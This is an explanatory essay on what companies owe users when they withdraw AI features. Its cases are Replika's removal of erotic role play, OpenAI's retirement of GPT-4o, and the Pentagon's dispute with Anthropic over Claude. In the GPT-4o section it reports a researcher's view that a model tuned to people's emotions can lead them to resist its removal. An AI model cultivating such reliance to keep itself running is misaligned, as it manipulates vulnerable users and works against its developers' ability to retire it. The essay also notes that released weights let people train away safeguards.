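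### When Replika changed

Some people depend on an AI product's personality as well as its function. Replika is an app whose chatbots act as friends or partners, and its maker, Luka, advertises it as "The AI companion who cares". Some subscribers paid for erotic role play. In February 2023 Luka removed this feature without warning, and chatbots that had flirted the day before replied "let's change the subject". Moderators of Replika's forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version.

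*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used software to classify the mood of 12,793 posts from those forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 per day before the change to 141 per day after it. People were also posting much more overall, so the share of negative posts is a better guide, and it rose from about a quarter to 38%. The study found no such rise around the same date in 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

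Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. The mental health posts were still under 1% of the total. The software also overcounted sadness. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled as sad and found that only 65 openly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to having lost their Replika altogether. People who post on a fan forum are probably more attached than most users. This is good evidence that the change distressed some people, but it does not show how many.

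In a separate experiment, the same team asked 320 people who used companion apps to imagine an update that made their companion cold and uninterested. Their average score for expected mourning was 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for people told that nothing had changed. When the company also offered to restore the old companion, the score was 39, so the offer reduced the extra mourning by only about a quarter. Among people whose companion had not changed, the offer raised the score from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

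Imagined grief is weaker evidence than real grief, but the result suggests that a right to go back helps but is not a complete remedy. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that companies would do better to avoid such changes in the first place.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, it restored GPT-4o as an option within days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. GPT-4o had been available there for 641 days, 451 of them as the default.

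Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an attachment to it. One user ran a creative business with the model as a "partner". Another said of a chatbot he had named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

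About half of the 31 posts that complained about lost choice in words such as "forced" also talked about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that used milder language about choice, or none. Thirty-one posts is a small number, and all 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. But the difference fits the idea that people were angry about how OpenAI removed the model, as well as about losing it.

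Replika's users seem to have taken their loss harder than ChatGPT's users did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts about the two updates, in which the Replika posts showed more sadness and more mentions of losing the companion entirely. This is unsurprising, since people choose Replika for companionship and many use ChatGPT for other things.

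The same difference affects what each company owes. Section 323 applies to services that a company should recognise as necessary for someone's protection. Luka sold care, so a user could at least argue that the section applies. OpenAI sold a general assistant, though it knew that some people relied on it when distressed. In either case, grief alone is not physical harm. A claim would be more plausible if a user in crisis hurt himself after a chatbot he relied on suddenly rejected him, but he would still have to show that the rejection caused the injury.

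Four days after the retirement, OpenAI also removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", which had given businesses the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT. Wu found that, as of August 2026, OpenAI had never offered a fixed version of that later model. The newest fixed version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024. A business that had tuned its instructions to the later model's behaviour could therefore move only to an older GPT-4o or to a different model.

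### When the feature itself is unsafe

A company can also have a duty to withdraw a feature because it is dangerous. The usual protections for customers then conflict with safety, since a longer notice period prolongs exposure to the danger.

Luka's removal of erotic role play began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to immediately stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The authority gave Luka 20 days to meet its requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed the feature worldwide. The danger was to children, and the order covered Italy, so Luka could probably have blocked the feature only for Italians and users of uncertain age, and warned adults elsewhere before changing anything.

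GPT-4o is a harder case. According to Wu, OpenAI described a fall in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards the protests as a warning, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, keeping the model to satisfy its most attached users prolongs the harm, but a sudden removal would hurt those same users most. A gradual withdrawal makes more sense here than it would for an exploding battery, because the danger builds over months and giving up the model is also risky.

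| Withdrawal | Notice | Phasing | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus II, from 2019 | Some patients report none | Sales ended before support did | None for a patient whose unit broke |
| Replika's erotic role play, February 2023 | None | None | The old version after seven weeks, for earlier users |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Announced as it happened | None for most users | GPT-5, then GPT-4o again within days |
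| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | Longer access in some customised chatbots | Newer models |

OpenAI handled the second GPT-4o withdrawal better than the first, mostly because it told users the date two weeks ahead. That is enough time to copy out useful conversations, but it is short for someone who has relied on a chatbot every night for a year.

The maker of a physical product can compare the danger of a feature with the danger of losing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fall-detecting wristband has 100,000 wearers, a battery fault burns 2 of them a month, and the alarms prevent 10 serious injuries a month. If a replacement will take two months, switching off every wristband today would avoid 4 burns but allow 20 serious injuries, so the maker should warn people, leave the alarms on and let wearers decide. If the fault caused 30 equally serious burns a month, the maker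 should switch the wristbands off at once and tell every wearer and emergency contact the same day. Either decision requires an estimate of how much good the feature does, which few companies publish.

### The Pentagon and Claude

Institutions depend on AI models too. In 2026, the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, contested Anthropic's power over Claude, a model the department used.

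American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contracts barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop these limits. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep compromised suppliers out of sensitive systems.

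In a four-page memo giving the Pentagon's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. A driver might have the same fear about a lender who can shut off the car remotely.

Anthropic sued in two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reviewed the evidence on 27 August. Once Anthropic had given its model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not access, change or shut down the copy, or see what anyone typed into it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The judge found that the government had no evidence of a back door, ruled that it had illegally punished Anthropic for its public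 criticism, and set the designation aside.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops performing its function, whatever their motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but noted that the company shapes each new version in training. The Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had not meant the law to cover a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product.

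On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. The court had not decided by late November.

The two rulings applied different laws, but together they show what a customer gains from holding its own copy of a model. The copy protects the customer from a sudden cut-off, but gives much less protection over several years, because the customer will eventually want a newer model and the developer decides how that model behaves. A hospital with a fixed version of a rented model is in the same position, except that the developer can also retire the version.

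Supporters of the Pentagon argue that this dependence is unacceptable in war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute said a supplier embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. If that is accurate, the complaint is fair. The Pentagon would have the same problem as the sheriff's deputy who waited on the phone with Volkswagen's contractor.

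Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be catastrophic. A maker that expects its product to fail in some use would normally have to warn against it, so a limit on that use can be part of a safety duty. The ban on mass surveillance rested more on the company's values, though Anthropic also feared that Claude would collect more information on Americans than its user intended. Anthropic set both limits before the Pentagon came to depend on the model, wrote them into the contract and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A supplier can most easily defend such limits under these conditions. Cutting off a customer in the middle of an operation would be much harder to justify, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had done so or could.

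In this dispute the customer withdrew the service, and some of its staff had little warning. The Pentagon had six months, but the federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately. The health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" on 2 March, three days after the President's order. An institution that relies on a model should identify its dependencies and alternatives in advance, because no duty on the developer can help if the institution's own leaders end the service.

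### What each duty would cost

Reformers could impose five duties on a company that withdraws a feature people depend on. They differ greatly in cost.

Notice is the cheapest obligation for a company to meet. Its length should depend on how long customers need to replace the feature, perhaps two weeks for a vest and six months or more for a hospital tool. The main exception is a feature dangerous enough to end at once, for which notice should arrive with the withdrawal. Notice should also reach people who depend on the feature but don't pay for it, such as the daughter who has stopped phoning. Nobody seems to have tested whether a long notice period is kinder than a short one for users attached to a chatbot, though one user in Lai's study wished for "a chance to say goodbye".

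An overlap period, in which the old version keeps running beside the new one, costs more per user as people leave. Suppose an old model needs $50,000 of computing a month however few people use it. That is 50 cents each for 100,000 users, but $100 each for 500. A developer could reasonably charge the last users more or set a final date. An overlap also keeps the old version's faults in use. It is most useful to businesses that must test a replacement, and least useful when the old version is dangerous.

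A company owes users a safe fallback for when the feature stops. A treadmill can lock, and a wristband can announce each morning that it no longer detects falls. In&motion could release a final update that removes the yearly online check, so that vests people own would keep their last working algorithm. Such measures are easy to add if engineers plan for them at the start, but may be impossible once the company has dismissed its staff. This duty does the most for physical safety because it also protects people who never read the notice. However, a vest running old software will gradually become outdated, and its owner may not know.

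Data export lets customers take their records elsewhere. A diabetic could give years of readings to a new doctor, and a business could move its instructions and test cases to another model. An export would do less for the user who said that Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o, since it would contain the conversations but not the model. Exported chats can also leak, and conversations with an AI companion are among the most private records a person has. Companies should release exports only to the account holder, after verifying their identity.

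Publishing the code or the model would do the most to keep a withdrawn feature working. Outside engineers could then maintain the software for a discontinued hub or an implant, though a patient would still need someone to make the parts. But attackers could also search the code for weaknesses in devices that nobody patches any more. For a device that can hurt its user, giving approved repairers private access is therefore safer.

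With an AI model, the equivalent is to release its weights, the numbers that produce its answers. The developer cannot recall the copies or stop people from training away the safeguards, so a powerful model could help someone break into computer systems long after support had ended. Release also makes no sense for a model that the developer withdrew because it was harming people. Few of those who miss the model could run it at home, since large models need expensive computers.

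Most customers who need continuity would have it if someone other than the developer could run the model, even if the weights were not public. The Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic shows that this can work, because a cloud provider or contractor held a copy that Anthropic could not shut down. A developer could make a similar arrangement for hospitals, with a provider bound to run the retired version for a fixed period and keep its safeguards in place. The customers would pay for it, and the provider would need a way to stop the model if someone found a lethal fault.
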